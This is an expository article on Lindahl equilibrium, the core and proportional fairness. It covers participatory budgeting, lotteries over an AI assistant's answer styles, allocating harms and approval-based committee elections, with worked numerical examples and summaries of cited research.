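# Lindahl Equilibrium and Proportional Fairness for AI Systems That Serve Groups with Different Values

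## Personalized prices for shared goods: Lindahl, Foley and the core

In economics, a Lindahl equilibrium is an outcome for a set of shared goods, together with a personalized price for each person and each good. At these prices, each person, spending their own share of the budget, would choose that outcome, and the prices together cover its cost. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed the idea in 1919 as a theory of just taxation, and Duncan Foley gave it a general mathematical form in 1970. It applies wherever people who want different things must share one result, such as a city budget, an elected committee, or an AI system whose behaviour has to suit users with conflicting values.

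### Why one price fails

A public good benefits many people at once, and one person's use leaves no less for others. The economist Paul Samuelson contrasted bread with an outdoor circus and with national defence. Bread sells at a single price, and people who like it more buy more. Everyone gets the same quantity of a public good, so for people with different tastes to agree on it, they must face different prices. Munagala, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Core for Committee Selection via Multilinear Extension and Market Clearing*, draw the same contrast between an ordinary market and a Lindahl equilibrium, in which people face different prices for a common bundle.

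Two neighbours, A and B, share a good that costs 8 a unit. A will pay up to 10 − q for the q-th unit, and B will pay up to 6 − q.

| Unit | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to both | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

If A and B split the cost evenly, at 4 a unit each, A wants 6 units and B wants 2. If they compromise on 4 units, B pays 16 for something B values at 14, so B would rather have nothing. If each buys alone at the full price of 8, A buys 2 units and B buys none, even though a third unit would be worth 10 to them together and cost 8. If A instead pays 6 a unit and B pays 2, which together cover the price of 8, both want 4 units, because the fourth unit is worth exactly 6 to A and 2 to B. Each then gets 6 more in value than they pay.

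### From Lindahl's bargain to Foley's theorem

In *Just Taxation*, the English translation of a chapter from his 1919 book, Lindahl (1958) began by asking how two categories of taxpayers, A "relatively well-to-do" and B "relatively poor", should divide the cost of collective goods. He treated the bargain as a kind of market, in which the share of the cost that A leaves to B is in effect the price at which A offers B the good, and vice versa. *Axiomatization of ratio equilibria in public good economies* (van den Nouweland, Tijs and Wooders, 2002) reproduces his diagram, which has A's share of the cost on the horizontal axis. One curve shows the total spending that A would approve at each share, and another shows the total that B would approve. The curves cross at the only division of the cost at which both approve the same total. With the numbers above, if A bears a share s of the cost, A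 wants 10 − 8s units and B wants 6 − 8(1 − s). The two are equal when s is three quarters, and both then want 4 units.

Lindahl took the aim of consent from his teacher Knut Wicksell, who wrote on the subject in 1896, but their approaches lead to different kinds of agreement. Hammond and Villar (1998), in *Efficiency with Non-Convexities*, call Wicksell's a negative consensus, in which no change in spending and taxes would win everybody's approval. Lindahl's prices bring about a positive consensus, in which everyone regards the same level of provision as the best they can afford. Once in place, four units at 4 each would be a negative consensus even though B is worse off than with no good at all, because any change that helped B would make A worse off.

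Samuelson gave the efficiency condition in 1954. The amount of a public good is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody losing, when everyone's marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each of them) add up to the marginal cost. In the table this happens at the fourth unit, where 6 + 2 = 8. The historian of economics J. Daniel Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson named Wicksell and Lindahl among his few predecessors, and doubted that any market or vote could find the optimum while people can hide their valuations. Samuelson's condition doesn't determine how to split the cost. If A's and B's valuations do not depend on what they have already paid, 4 units are efficient however they divide the total of 32. Lindahl's prices also determine the split, because each person pays, for every unit, what the last unit is worth to them.

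Foley (1970), in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*, extended the idea from two taxpayers to an economy with any number of people and goods. Everyone faces the same prices for private goods, but each person has their own prices for public goods. Foley proved that an equilibrium exists using a fixed-point argument, which shows that some set of prices needs no further adjustment but gives no practical way to find it. He also proved that every equilibrium lies in the core, meaning that no group of people could take their own resources, produce public goods for themselves and all end up better off. In the neighbours example, A could gain 1 alone and B nothing, while each gains 6 in the equilibrium. Under the even split at 4 units, B loses 2 and would do better alone.

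The existence proof makes assumptions that do not always hold. As Munagala and colleagues state them, each person's utility must be continuous, never fall as the amount of a good rises, and be concave, meaning that each further unit adds no more utility than the one before. Spending on a bridge violates concavity, because the first half of the money does not produce a usable bridge and the second half does.

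Foley's definition is not the only way to formalize the 1919 text. Nouweland (2015), in *Lindahl and Equilibrium*, finds that the equilibrium now named after Lindahl differs from what he wrote, and argues that a lesser-known concept, ratio equilibrium, fits his text better. In a ratio equilibrium, each person takes as given a fraction of the total cost instead of a price per unit. The two concepts coincide when every unit costs the same. If each unit costs 8, for example, paying 6 per unit is the same as paying three quarters of the total cost. The concepts can differ when later units cost more than earlier ones. Prices that add up to the cost of the last unit then raise more than the total cost, and somebody has to receive the surplus. In a ratio equilibrium, payments always add up to exactly the total cost.

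van den Nouweland and colleagues gave the ratio version an axiomatic defence. They proved that it is the only solution satisfying three conditions, of which the most distinctive is consistency. If some people leave the negotiation with their cost shares fixed, those who remain should have no reason to change the outcome. With A committed to three quarters, B faces a price of 2 and still picks 4 units.

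Anich and Van Essen (2025) argue in *Just Lindahl Taxation* that Lindahl outcomes can violate ordinary intuitions about economic justice. Each person's price depends on how much they benefit, so if A values a clinic highly because A is ill, A pays 6 of every 8 whether rich or poor. Their proposal replaces each person's single price with a price schedule, in which the price can vary with the quantity. This is a special case of cost-share equilibrium.

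### Prices that nobody pays

The question of who should pay largely falls away when the money is already there. This is the situation in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how a city should spend a small part of its budget. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, adapted Lindahl equilibrium to it. Their model has n voters, a budget B and a list of projects. An allocation x gives an amount of money xⱼ to each project j, and voter i faces a personalized price pᵢⱼ for each unit of money that goes to project j. Each voter has an entitlement, an assigned share of the budget, equal to B/n. The prices and the allocation x form a Lindahl equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

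1. For every voter i, x is the best affordable allocation. It maximizes i's utility Uᵢ(y) among all allocations y whose cost at i's own prices, Σⱼ pᵢⱼyⱼ, is at most B/n.
2. The allocation x also maximizes the profit of an imaginary producer who collects all the voters' prices and pays for the projects. That profit is Σⱼ(Σᵢ pᵢⱼ)zⱼ − Σⱼzⱼ, and the producer may choose any amounts zⱼ ≥ 0.

The profit condition makes prices cover costs. If the voters' prices for a project added up to more than 1, the producer could earn without limit by expanding the project, so no maximum would exist. If they added up to less than 1, the producer would lose money on every unit and would fund none of it. So the prices add up to exactly 1 for a funded project and at most 1 for an unfunded one. A voter's price for a funded project is therefore the share of its spending that comes out of that voter's entitlement.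 If pᵢⱼ is 0.02, two cents of every dollar that goes to project j come out of voter i's entitlement.

Suppose 100 voters share a budget of 1, so each is entitled to 0.01. Fifty-one voters care only about project 1, and 49 care only about project 2. Each of the 51 faces a price of 1/51 for project 1 and zero for project 2, while each of the 49 faces a price of zero for project 1 and 1/49 for project 2. A member of the larger group can then afford 0.51 of project 1, and a member of the smaller group can afford 0.49 of project 2. Each voter is indifferent to the project that costs them nothing, so everyone is content with the same allocation of 51% to project 1 and 49% to project 2.

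Voters don't actually pay any of this money. The city has already raised the budget, and voters have no other use for unspent entitlements. Fain and colleagues call the prices "purely hypothetical" and eliminate them by rewriting the equilibrium as a condition on the allocation alone. When utilities are linear, that allocation is the one that maximizes the Nash product, the product of everyone's utilities. Since a resident who badly needs a clinic isn't actually charged extra, the moral objection about the sick taxpayer now applies mainly to how entitlements are set. Making them equal is a choice. Kroer and Peters (2025), who study how to divide a fixed budget among public goods, let people have different weights, but the mathematics doesn't determine which weights are right.

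### Why an equilibrium lies in the core

In the fixed-budget model, Fain and colleagues define an allocation x as being in the core if no group S could take its proportional share of the budget, |S|B/n, and pay for another allocation y that every member of S strictly prefers. Munagala and colleagues interpret this as fair taxation. If B/n is each person's tax contribution, no group could have spent its own taxes to make all its members better off. When the group is a single person, this means that they do at least as well as they would by spending B/n on themselves. When the group includes everyone, it means that there is no other use of the full budget that everyone would prefer.

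To prove that a Lindahl equilibrium passes this test, suppose instead that some group S can afford an alternative y that all its members strictly prefer.

- Since x was the best allocation each member could afford, y must be too expensive for each of them: Σⱼ pᵢⱼyⱼ > B/n for every i in S.
- Adding up over the group, the members' prices for y come to more than |S|B/n.
- Prices are never negative, so all n voters' prices for y together come to at least as much.
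- For every project the voters' prices add up to at most 1, so this total cannot exceed the actual cost of y, which is Σⱼyⱼ.

Hence y costs more than |S|B/n, the group's combined entitlement. The argument is appealing largely because it applies to groups of any size, whatever their members have in common, so nobody has to list the relevant minorities in advance. The same steps work with unequal entitlements if each person's own entitlement replaces B/n.

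Under this definition, a breakaway group has to fund everything in y from its own share. In a real city, its members would go on using the streetlights that everybody else paid for. The core is therefore better understood as a standard for what a group can claim in its own right than as a forecast of who would secede.

### Three rival rules

Fain and colleagues use three small examples to distinguish the core from other ideas of a fair budget. The versions below have 100 voters, a budget of 1 and linear utilities, so a voter's utility from a project is its value to them times its funding.

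| What the voters value | Rival rule | Result of that rule | Lindahl equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 value only project 1; 49 value only project 2 | Majority rule | All to project 1 | 51% and 49% |
| 50 value project 1 at 3/5; 50 value project 2 at 3/5; all value project 3 at 2/5 | A separate slice for each person | Half to project 1, half to project 2 | All to project 3 |
| 99 value only project 1; 1 values only project 2 | Help the worst-off first | Half to each | 99% and 1% |

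Majority rule fails because the 49 voters receive nothing, although their share of the budget would buy 0.49 of the project they want.

Giving each person a separate slice of the budget to spend protects every minority, but it doesn't take advantage of the goods being shared. When each voter puts their slice of 0.01 into their own favourite project, everyone gets a utility of 0.3. Everyone would get 0.4 if they all backed project 3, which is nobody's favourite. The whole electorate therefore has an objection to the first allocation, so that allocation is outside the core.

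The same example shows that the core can contain allocations other than the equilibrium. Suppose the city puts 90% into project 3 and 10% into project 1. Project 1's supporters then get 0.42 and project 2's get 0.36. Project 2's supporters could secure only 0.3 alone, and no other use of the full budget is better for everybody. This allocation is therefore also in the core, though no personalized prices support it. Core membership rules out certain complaints, but the gains from sharing may still be split unevenly.

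Helping the worst-off first is harder to dismiss, since many people think that is what fairness means. In the third example it gives one voter as much of the budget as the other 99 combined, and Fain and colleagues object that it favours that voter at everyone else's expense. A defender could reply that the size of each group should not decide the split when needs differ, but the example specifies only which project each person wants, not what anyone needs. The rule also depends on comparing utilities across people. Doubling the numbers that describe the lone voter's utility reduces that voter's share from half to one third. The core allocation stays at 99 to 1, because the core uses only each person's own ranking of the outcomes and the size of their entitlement.

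## Dividing a budget or a probability among groups

The fixed-budget model also covers decisions that involve no money. Suppose ten users share an AI assistant that can answer in several styles, and its operator must decide how often to use each style. The frequencies add up to 1, just as spending adds up to the budget, and each user has an entitlement of one tenth. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) state the theory for lotteries over options in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*. The calculation is the same for budgets and lotteries, but linear utilities are easier to defend for lotteries, because doubling the probability of an answer doubles its contribution to expected utility, while doubling a library's budget doesn't necessarily double its value to anyone.

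### The procedure

1. List the options. The result can only mix what is on the list.
2. Set the entitlements. Equal shares are the usual default, but the method works with any weights.
3. Obtain utilities, one number for each person and option. Multiplying all of one person's numbers by a constant changes nothing. Adding a constant does, so zero needs a definite meaning, such as "no use to me".
4. Compute the allocation that maximizes the Nash product.
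5. Check the result with the fairness test described below, which takes one sum per option.

In this section's example, six users value answer style A at 1, four value style B at 1, and each group values the other's style at 0. With only A and B available, the result is 60% A and 40% B. Adding a compromise style C, which all ten users value at 0.55, changes the result to 11.1% A, 0% B and 88.9% C. Each of the six A users then gets a utility of 0.111 + 0.889 × 0.55 = 0.6, and each of the four B users gets 0.889 × 0.55 = 0.489.

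The shares depend on what the users count as zero. If they reasoned that any answer is better than none, and so added 1 to every number, A's share would be 31% instead of 11%.

### Prices, fairness and the Nash product

With linear utilities, a person spends only on the options that give the most value per unit of price. To want a mixture, they must get the same value per unit of price from everything in it, so their prices must be proportional to their values. Kroer and Peters (2026), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, derive the price formula from this fact and from the fact that everyone spends their whole entitlement:

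pᵢⱼ = Bᵢ × vᵢⱼ / uᵢ(x)

Here Bᵢ is person i's entitlement, vᵢⱼ is their value for option j, and uᵢ(x) is their total utility from allocation x. An A user's price for A is 0.1 × 1 / 0.6 = 0.167.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six A users | 0.167 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.1 |
| Each of the four B users | 0 | 0.205 | 0.113 | 0.1 |
| All ten together | 1 | 0.818 | 1 | 1 |

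The prices for A and C add up to exactly 1 and those for B to less, so B gets nothing.

The bottom row is also the test for proportional fairness, a standard that Frank Kelly introduced in the late 1990s for sharing bandwidth in communication networks. An allocation is proportionally fair if moving to any alternative would change people's utilities by an average of zero percent or less, with each person weighted by their entitlement. When utilities are linear, we only need to check moves to each single option, and an allocation passes if Σᵢ Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ(x) is at most 1 for every option j. For example, moving entirely to C would lower each A user's utility by 8.3% and raise each B user's by 12.5%, which averages to zero when weighted 60 to 40. Moving entirely to B gives an average change of −18%.

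The prices and the test coincide because of a general theorem. When utilities are linear and options have no caps, the allocations in Lindahl equilibrium are the same as those that are proportionally fair and those that maximize the Nash product. If entitlements differ, each person's utility in the Nash product is raised to the power of their entitlement. Cookson and colleagues prove the theorem through a cycle of implications, in which each property implies the next and the last implies the first.

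- *Equilibrium implies fairness.* At their equilibrium prices, nobody can get more utility per unit of entitlement than they already do. An alternative that would give someone r times their present utility therefore costs them at least r times their entitlement. Everybody's prices for an option add up to at most 1, so these costs cannot exceed the budget in total, and the average r cannot exceed 1.
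- *Fairness implies the largest Nash product.* A small step towards an alternative changes the sum of the logarithms of utilities in proportion to the average percentage change. Fairness means that no step raises the sum, and because the logarithm is concave, an allocation that no small step can improve is the best overall.
- *The largest Nash product implies equilibrium.* At the maximum, every option in use has the same marginal effect on the sum of logarithms, and no unused option has a larger one. Written out with the price formula, these conditions make the prices add up to 1 for each option in use and to at most 1 for the others.

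Each person gets the same utility in every allocation that satisfies the theorem, and nobody gets zero. Tao and Zheng (2025), in *Fisher Meets Lindahl*, extend the link with the Nash product to all concave utilities for which doubling every amount doubles the utility. For other concave utilities, an equilibrium may not maximize the Nash product, but they prove that it still achieves at least 69% of the maximum.

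The ten-user result is in the core, as any equilibrium must be. With their own 60%, the six A users could secure exactly the 0.6 they already have. The four B users could secure only 0.4 on their own. To improve on the result, a mixed group would have to give one A user and one B user more than 1.089 between them. C is the best option for such a pair and gives them 1.1 times the group's share of the decision, so a group of nine or fewer can give them at most 0.99. The fairness test rules out an improvement for all ten together.

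All of the gain from the compromise goes to the B users. Adding C to the list raises their utility from 0.4 to 0.489 and leaves the A users at 0.6. Only the six A users value A, so as long as A is in use, each of them pays a sixth of its cost, and the price formula fixes their utility at 0.6. An allocation of 20% A and 80% C is also in the core, and gives the A users 0.64 and the B users 0.44. Someone who thinks the A users deserve part of the gain could defend this allocation, but it is not an equilibrium.

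### Comparison with other rules

| Rule | Allocation | A users | B users | Largest sum in the fairness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 11.1% A, 88.9% C | 0.6 | 0.489 | 1 |
| Highest total utility | All A | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| Worst-off first | All C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Split by group size, ignoring C | 60% A, 40% B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.10 |

The last column gives an upper limit on how far an allocation is from the core. If the largest sum is α, no group can use its own share to give every member more than α times their present utility. All C misses the core by 9%, because the six A users could get 0.6 on their own instead of 0.55. How serious this objection is depends on whether one thinks a majority should give up something so that everyone ends up equal.

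All A has the highest total utility, with 6 against 5.5 for C and 4 for B, but it leaves four users with nothing. Like the worst-off-first rule, maximizing total utility also depends on the scale each person uses. If the B users doubled their utility numbers, B would have the highest total, at 8.

*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) gives another argument for the Nash product by proving that its allocation can always be divided so that each person's share goes only to options they value. In the example, the A users put 11.1 points into A and 48.9 into C, and the B users put all 40 of theirs into C. Under the highest-total rule, the B users' 40 points go to a style that is useless to them.

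A 2002 result by Anna Bogomolnaia and colleagues explains why the formula uses logarithms. Suppose a rule maximizes the sum of some function f of people's utilities, and several groups want entirely separate things. Each group gets a share x equal to its share of the population only if x times the slope of f at x is the same for every x. Apart from rescaling, the logarithm is the only function with this property.

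### Computing the allocation by re-dividing shares

A simple procedure called proportional response reaches the same allocation without an optimization program. It starts from any allocation that includes every option. In each round, everyone re-divides their own share among the options in proportion to the utility each option currently gives them, and the new allocation is the sum of what everyone assigned to each option.

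If the ten users start with a third for each style, an A user gets 0.333 from A and 0.183 from C, so 64.5% of their share goes to A and 35.5% to C. The B users do the same with B and C. Adding up the shares gives 0.387 for A, 0.258 for B and 0.355 for C. Each option's new share is its old share multiplied by its sum in the fairness test, which is 1.16 for A, 0.77 for B and 1.06 for C. Repeating this step increases the shares of options whose sum is above 1 and reduces the shares of those below 1, until every option still in use has a sum of exactly 1.

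In this example, A's share first grows and then declines. After ten rounds the allocation is roughly 32% A, 13% B and 55% C, and after a hundred it is within 0.1 percentage points of the equilibrium.

Brandl and colleagues trace the procedure to Thomas Cover, who published it in 1984 as a way to choose an investment portfolio. It was known to converge, but for almost forty years nobody had proved how fast. Kroer and Peters show that if everyone starts by dividing their share equally among the options they value, after t rounds the entitlement-weighted sum of log utilities is within B·log(m)/t of its maximum, where B is the budget and m is the number of options. With three options and a budget of 1, the gap after 100 rounds is at most 0.011. Renbo Zhao had independently found the same rate in 2023.

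The guarantee for fairness itself is much weaker. For ten people and three options, Kroer and Peters's bound ensures only that no sum in the fairness test exceeds about 9.4 after 100 rounds, which is nearly useless. In the example, the largest sum is below 1.001 by then. It therefore makes more sense to compute the sums directly and stop when the largest is close enough to 1 than to fix the number of rounds in advance.

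### Options with funding caps

Many options can use only a limited amount of funding. For example, a playground that costs $200,000 doesn't need $300,000. When options have funding caps, the allocation that maximizes the Nash product may not be a Lindahl equilibrium. In an example from Kroer and Peters, three people have an entitlement of 2 each, and project 1 has a cap of 3.

| | Project 1 (cap 3) | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 |
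|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value to person 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to person 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest Nash product | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lindahl equilibrium | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Without the cap, both rules would put 4 into project 1 and 2 into project 4. The cap frees one unit that persons 1 and 2 would have spent together. Maximizing the Nash product gives this unit to person 3, because the product of utilities is then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, against 3.5 × 3.5 × 2 = 24.5 in the equilibrium. Persons 1 and 2 can justifiably object, because their combined entitlement of 4 would pay for project 1 in full and leave half a unit for each person's own project, giving them 3.5 each instead of 3. The Nash allocation is therefore outside the core, though no group can use its own share to more than double every member's utility.

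Kroer and Peters solve the problem by keeping track of whose money goes where. Their program chooses contributions bᵢⱼ, the part of person i's entitlement that goes to option j, and maximizes

Σ bᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / pᵢⱼ), where pᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ / xⱼ

As before, a person's price is their share of the option's funding. The program therefore weights each unit of money by the logarithm of the value its owner gets per unit of price, which favours options that people value highly and whose cost many people share. Nobody can contribute more than their entitlement, and no option can receive more than its cap. Since people contribute only to options they value, the program cannot move the money of persons 1 and 2 to project 4. The program is also convex, so standard solvers can find its best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

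Fain and colleagues asked in 2016 whether an algorithm could efficiently compute a Lindahl equilibrium when options have caps. Kroer and Peters settled the question by proving that an algorithm can find one to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Some approximation is unavoidable, because even small examples with whole-number values can have irrational equilibrium shares.

Caps can also leave part of a person's entitlement unspent, if the projects that person values are all full, and they can allow several equilibria that treat people differently. Suppose two people each have an entitlement of 1. Both value a project with a cap of 1, and each also values a project that the other doesn't. Any division of the shared project's cost between them is an equilibrium. If person 2 pays all of it, person 1 gets a utility of 2 and person 2 gets 1. The program's solution splits the cost equally,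 which seems right here, but Kroer and Peters leave open whether its solution always determines everyone's utility.

They also tested the program on Pabulib, a public collection of participatory budgeting votes. The slowest case, a Warsaw election with 14,897 voters and 134 projects, took a commercial solver about 14 minutes, or 25 including setup. Computation is therefore not a serious obstacle for a city.

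### Does it change the outcome of real votes?

Fain and colleagues compared the core with a simpler rule that maximizes total utility, using data from seven elections run on Stanford University's participatory budgeting platform. The elections had between 200 and 3,000 voters and at most 30 projects, and voters could typically approve four or five. The researchers defined a voter's utility as the number of approved projects that were funded, counting partly funded projects as fractions. They computed core allocations with a heuristic that was not guaranteed to work but did on all seven datasets. The simpler rule funded projects in order of votes per dollar.

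When their allocations were rounded to whole projects, the two rules chose the same projects in almost every election. Fain and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that voters' preferences may have been roughly independent, with no large minority wanting something quite different from the majority.

The Boston figures suggest that rounding also helped the two rules reach the same result. The city had $1 million and ten candidate projects. Before rounding, the rules allocated about $190,000 differently. The core allocation paid for part of a dance studio and a gym, while the simpler rule put more into bike lanes and a running track. After rounding, both rules funded the same five projects in full, leaving $219,400, which was less than the cost of any remaining project. The result is good evidence that simple approval voting can be fair where tastes overlap. It is much weaker evidence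 about groups with opposed values, for whom the two rules can differ as much as they do in the ten-user example.

### When the options are harms

Some shared decisions, such as where to put a landfill or which district loses power during a shortage, distribute burdens rather than benefits. Cookson and colleagues show that the theory for benefits cannot be applied to burdens just by making the utilities negative.

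The usual definition of the core fails first when the options are harms. A group that breaks away with 30% of a budget gives up the benefits of the other 70%, which discourages it from leaving. But a group that takes 30% of a decision about harms suffers only 30% of the harm, so almost any group would want to leave. With private chores, the definition can avoid this by requiring a breakaway group to do all the chores itself. A group can't take on everyone's burden from a landfill in the same way, because the landfill harms whoever lives near it.

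Lindahl equilibrium can still be defined for harms, but each person must now accept at least a fixed quota of harm, measured at their own prices, instead of spending at most a fixed entitlement. An allocation is an equilibrium exactly when it is proportionally fair with the inequality reversed, but it no longer maximizes a Nash product and can be clearly unfair. Suppose option 1 harms two people and option 2 harms one other person, all equally. In the only equilibrium where everyone bears some risk, option 1 has a probability of two thirds, because the two people it harms share its price and each needs twice as much of it to fill their quota. If option 1 harms k people, its probability is k/(k + 1), so a larger group is more likely to be harmed, which is the opposite of proportional representation.

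If, for every person, some option harms only that person, then under the equilibrium nobody bears more than 1/n of the worst harm they could face, where n is the number of people. Many real decisions don't include such an option for every person.

Cookson and colleagues propose two replacements for the core. The bounded-externality core limits the harm that a dissenting group may impose on outsiders. Every equilibrium in which everyone bears some cost satisfies it, including the unfair one above. In the completion core, a group controls only its proportional share of the probability, and each member assumes that the rest goes to whatever is worst for them. One rule always satisfies this second standard. It turns harms into goods by scoring each option on how much better it is for a person than their worst option, then maximizes the Nash product. The rule gives option 1 a probability of one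 third and option 2 two thirds, as the group sizes would suggest. For private chores, however, it can leave someone with more than 1/n of what doing all the chores would cost them, even though this is always avoidable. Cookson and colleagues leave open whether any natural rule works well in both settings.

The conversion also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. If the list above included a third option that harmed everyone ten times as much, every score for the first two would rise by 9. The rule would then put all the probability on option 2, and the person that option harms would be certain to bear the burden.

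## Choosing a short list that represents every group

The allocations so far could give each option any fraction of the total. But a council cannot seat 89% of a candidate or use half a bridge, so many groups have to choose a short list of whole options. On an approval ballot, the simplest kind, each voter marks the candidates they approve and prefers whichever committee contains more of them. The core carries over directly. With n voters and k seats, each voter is entitled to k/n of a seat.

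### A committee that fails the core

In *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections*, Gao, Sun and Vondrák (2025) give an example in which five voters fill three seats. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve candidates a, b and c, and voters 4 and 5 approve d and e. If the three candidates with the most votes win, the committee is a, b and c. Voters 4 and 5 can object, because they approve nobody on the committee and their share of the seats is 1.2, which is enough to elect d. Electing a, b and d removes the objection. Voters 1, 2 and 3 lose c, but they still have two candidates they approve, and their share of 1.8 seats entitles them to only one whole seat.

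A large group can go unprotected when its entitlement includes a fraction of a seat. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) imagine a vote in Durham, North Carolina, on four projects, with money for two. Slightly more than half of the voters want a school and a library, and slightly fewer than half want a college renovation and a museum. If the minority is 49% of voters, it is entitled to only 0.98 of a project, so funding just the majority's two projects is still in the core. A common remedy is the Droop quota, which lets a group claim one of k seats if it contains more than 1/(k + 1) of the voters. With two projects to fund, the threshold is one third, so the minority could claim one.

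### When no committee is in the core

Foley's proof that an equilibrium exists requires demand to change gradually as prices change. When candidates must be chosen whole, a tiny price rise can make a voter drop one candidate and switch to another, so there may be no prices at which everyone wants the same committee. The core can also be empty when voters can value some candidates more than others.

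| | Worth 3 | Worth 2 | Worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | a | b |
| Voter 4 | d | e | f |
| Voter 5 | e | f | d |
| Voter 6 | f | d | e |

Any committee of three includes at most one of a, b and c, or at most one of d, e and f. If it includes only a from the first three, voters 2 and 3 both prefer c, and as a third of the electorate they are entitled to one seat. If it includes only b, voters 1 and 3 prefer a, and if only c, voters 1 and 2 prefer b. The other three voters' preferences form the same cycle, so every possible committee has a pair of voters who can object to it. There is no equilibrium either, because the proof that an equilibrium lies in the core also holds when candidates can't be divided. If seats were divisible, half a seat for each of the six candidates would be an equilibrium.

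Cycles can also leave the core empty when voters only rank the candidates, as Pierczyński and Skowron show with an example in *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021). They prove that the core is never empty when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are in either direction from the voter's favourite.

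### Getting close to the core

One way round the problem is to start from a fractional Lindahl equilibrium, which does exist, and round it to whole candidates. Gao and colleagues do this for approval ballots in roughly four steps:

1. Compute a fractional equilibrium for a committee smaller than the one needed.
2. Multiply every candidate's share by a constant of at least 2, up to a maximum of 1, and draw a committee at random with these shares as probabilities.
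3. Set aside the voters who do at least as well as in the fractional equilibrium. The equilibrium prices limit how many of them could gain from any alternative.
4. Repeat with the remaining voters and seats, and combine the results.

The equilibrium in the first step requires voters to have numerical utilities. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) requires only that they rank the outcomes. Each voter receives a random income and buys the best outcome they can afford. Suppose a voter's first choice costs 1/2, the second costs 1/3, and the voter's income is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. They then buy their first choice with probability 1/2, their second with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/3. Because income is random, a small price change shifts these probabilities only slightly, so a fixed-point argument works again. Rounding turns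 the equilibrium into a lottery over outcomes, and repeating the process for voters whom the first outcome leaves out gives a single outcome.

The resulting guarantees relax different parts of the core.

| Result | Preferences | Guarantee | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munagala and colleagues | Numerical values that add up | 9.27 | How many times more utility an alternative must give every objector |
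| Gao and colleagues | Approval ballots | 3.65 | How many times larger an objecting group must be than in the core |
| Song and Nguyen, single outcome | Any, if extra options never hurt | 6.24 | How many times larger an objecting group must be than in the core |
| Song and Nguyen, lottery | Any, if extra options never hurt | 63%, with a factor of 2 | Each voter's chance of being represented |

The figure of 6.24 improves on the bound of 32 that *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (Jiang, Munagala and Wang, 2019) proved for the same broad class of preferences. The paper also shows that no guarantee of this kind can be meaningfully below 2, even for rankings. Song and Nguyen's efficient method for computing an outcome has a factor of 11.6 and works when voters compare the result with a manageable number of alternatives.

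Guarantees that multiply the required group size by a constant factor are weak for small committees. With ten seats, 10% of the voters can claim one seat under the core. A factor of 3.65 raises that threshold to 36.5%, and a factor of 6.24 raises it to 62.4%. With three seats, even a factor of 3.65 raises the threshold above 100%, so no group is large enough to claim a seat, and the committee of a, b and c in the five-voter example would pass.

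The factor of 9.27 applies to how much a group's members would gain, not to the size of the group, so it makes no sense to call it worse than 6.24. A group's objection counts only if the alternative gives every member more than 9.27 times what they would get from the present committee plus any one extra candidate. For example, a voter who approves of three committee members and at least one candidate outside the committee would need an alternative with at least 38 candidates they approve of.

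In Song and Nguyen's lottery, each possible outcome comes with a set of voters whom it represents. Within that set, the number of voters who prefer any given alternative is at most twice what the core would allow. Every voter has at least a 63% chance of being in the set. If the limit is four times what the core would allow, that minimum chance rises to 95%.

### Every approval election has a core committee

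Whether the core could be empty with approval ballots was an open question from 2017 until September 2026, when Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that it never is. Their proof gives every voter a budget of 1, which makes the price of a seat n/k, and looks for payments that meet four conditions:

1. Each voter divides their budget between approved winners and an unspent reserve.
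2. A voter's reserve is at least as large as their payment to any one winner.
3. The supporters of any losing candidate hold less than n/k in reserve between them.
4. No winner receives more than n/k.

In the five-voter example, a seat costs 1.67. If a, b and d are elected, voters 1, 2 and 3 can each pay 1/3 to a and 1/3 to b and keep 1/3, while voters 4 and 5 can each pay 1/2 to d and keep 1/2. The supporters of c then have a total of 1 left, as do the supporters of e, so neither group can afford another seat. If a, b and c are elected, voters 4 and 5 support none of the winners and pay nothing. Together they keep 2, which is more than the 1.67 needed to elect d.

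A committee with payments like these is in the core. Suppose every member of some group prefers another set of candidates. Let each member keep paying the winners who are also in the new set, and pay their full reserve to each newcomer they approve. Each member gains more approved candidates than they lose, and their reserve is at least as large as any payment they drop, so each pays at least 1 in total. But no candidate in the new set collects more than n/k, and the newcomers collect less, so the new set costs more than the group's combined budget.

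#### The harmonic entropy rule

An older rule, Proportional Approval Voting, comes close to meeting the conditions. For each voter, a committee gets 1 point for the first member the voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the most points wins. Becker and colleagues show that this matches a system in which each voter splits their budget evenly between their approved winners and their reserve. The even split always meets the first three conditions, but it can charge voters too much for candidates they approve in common.

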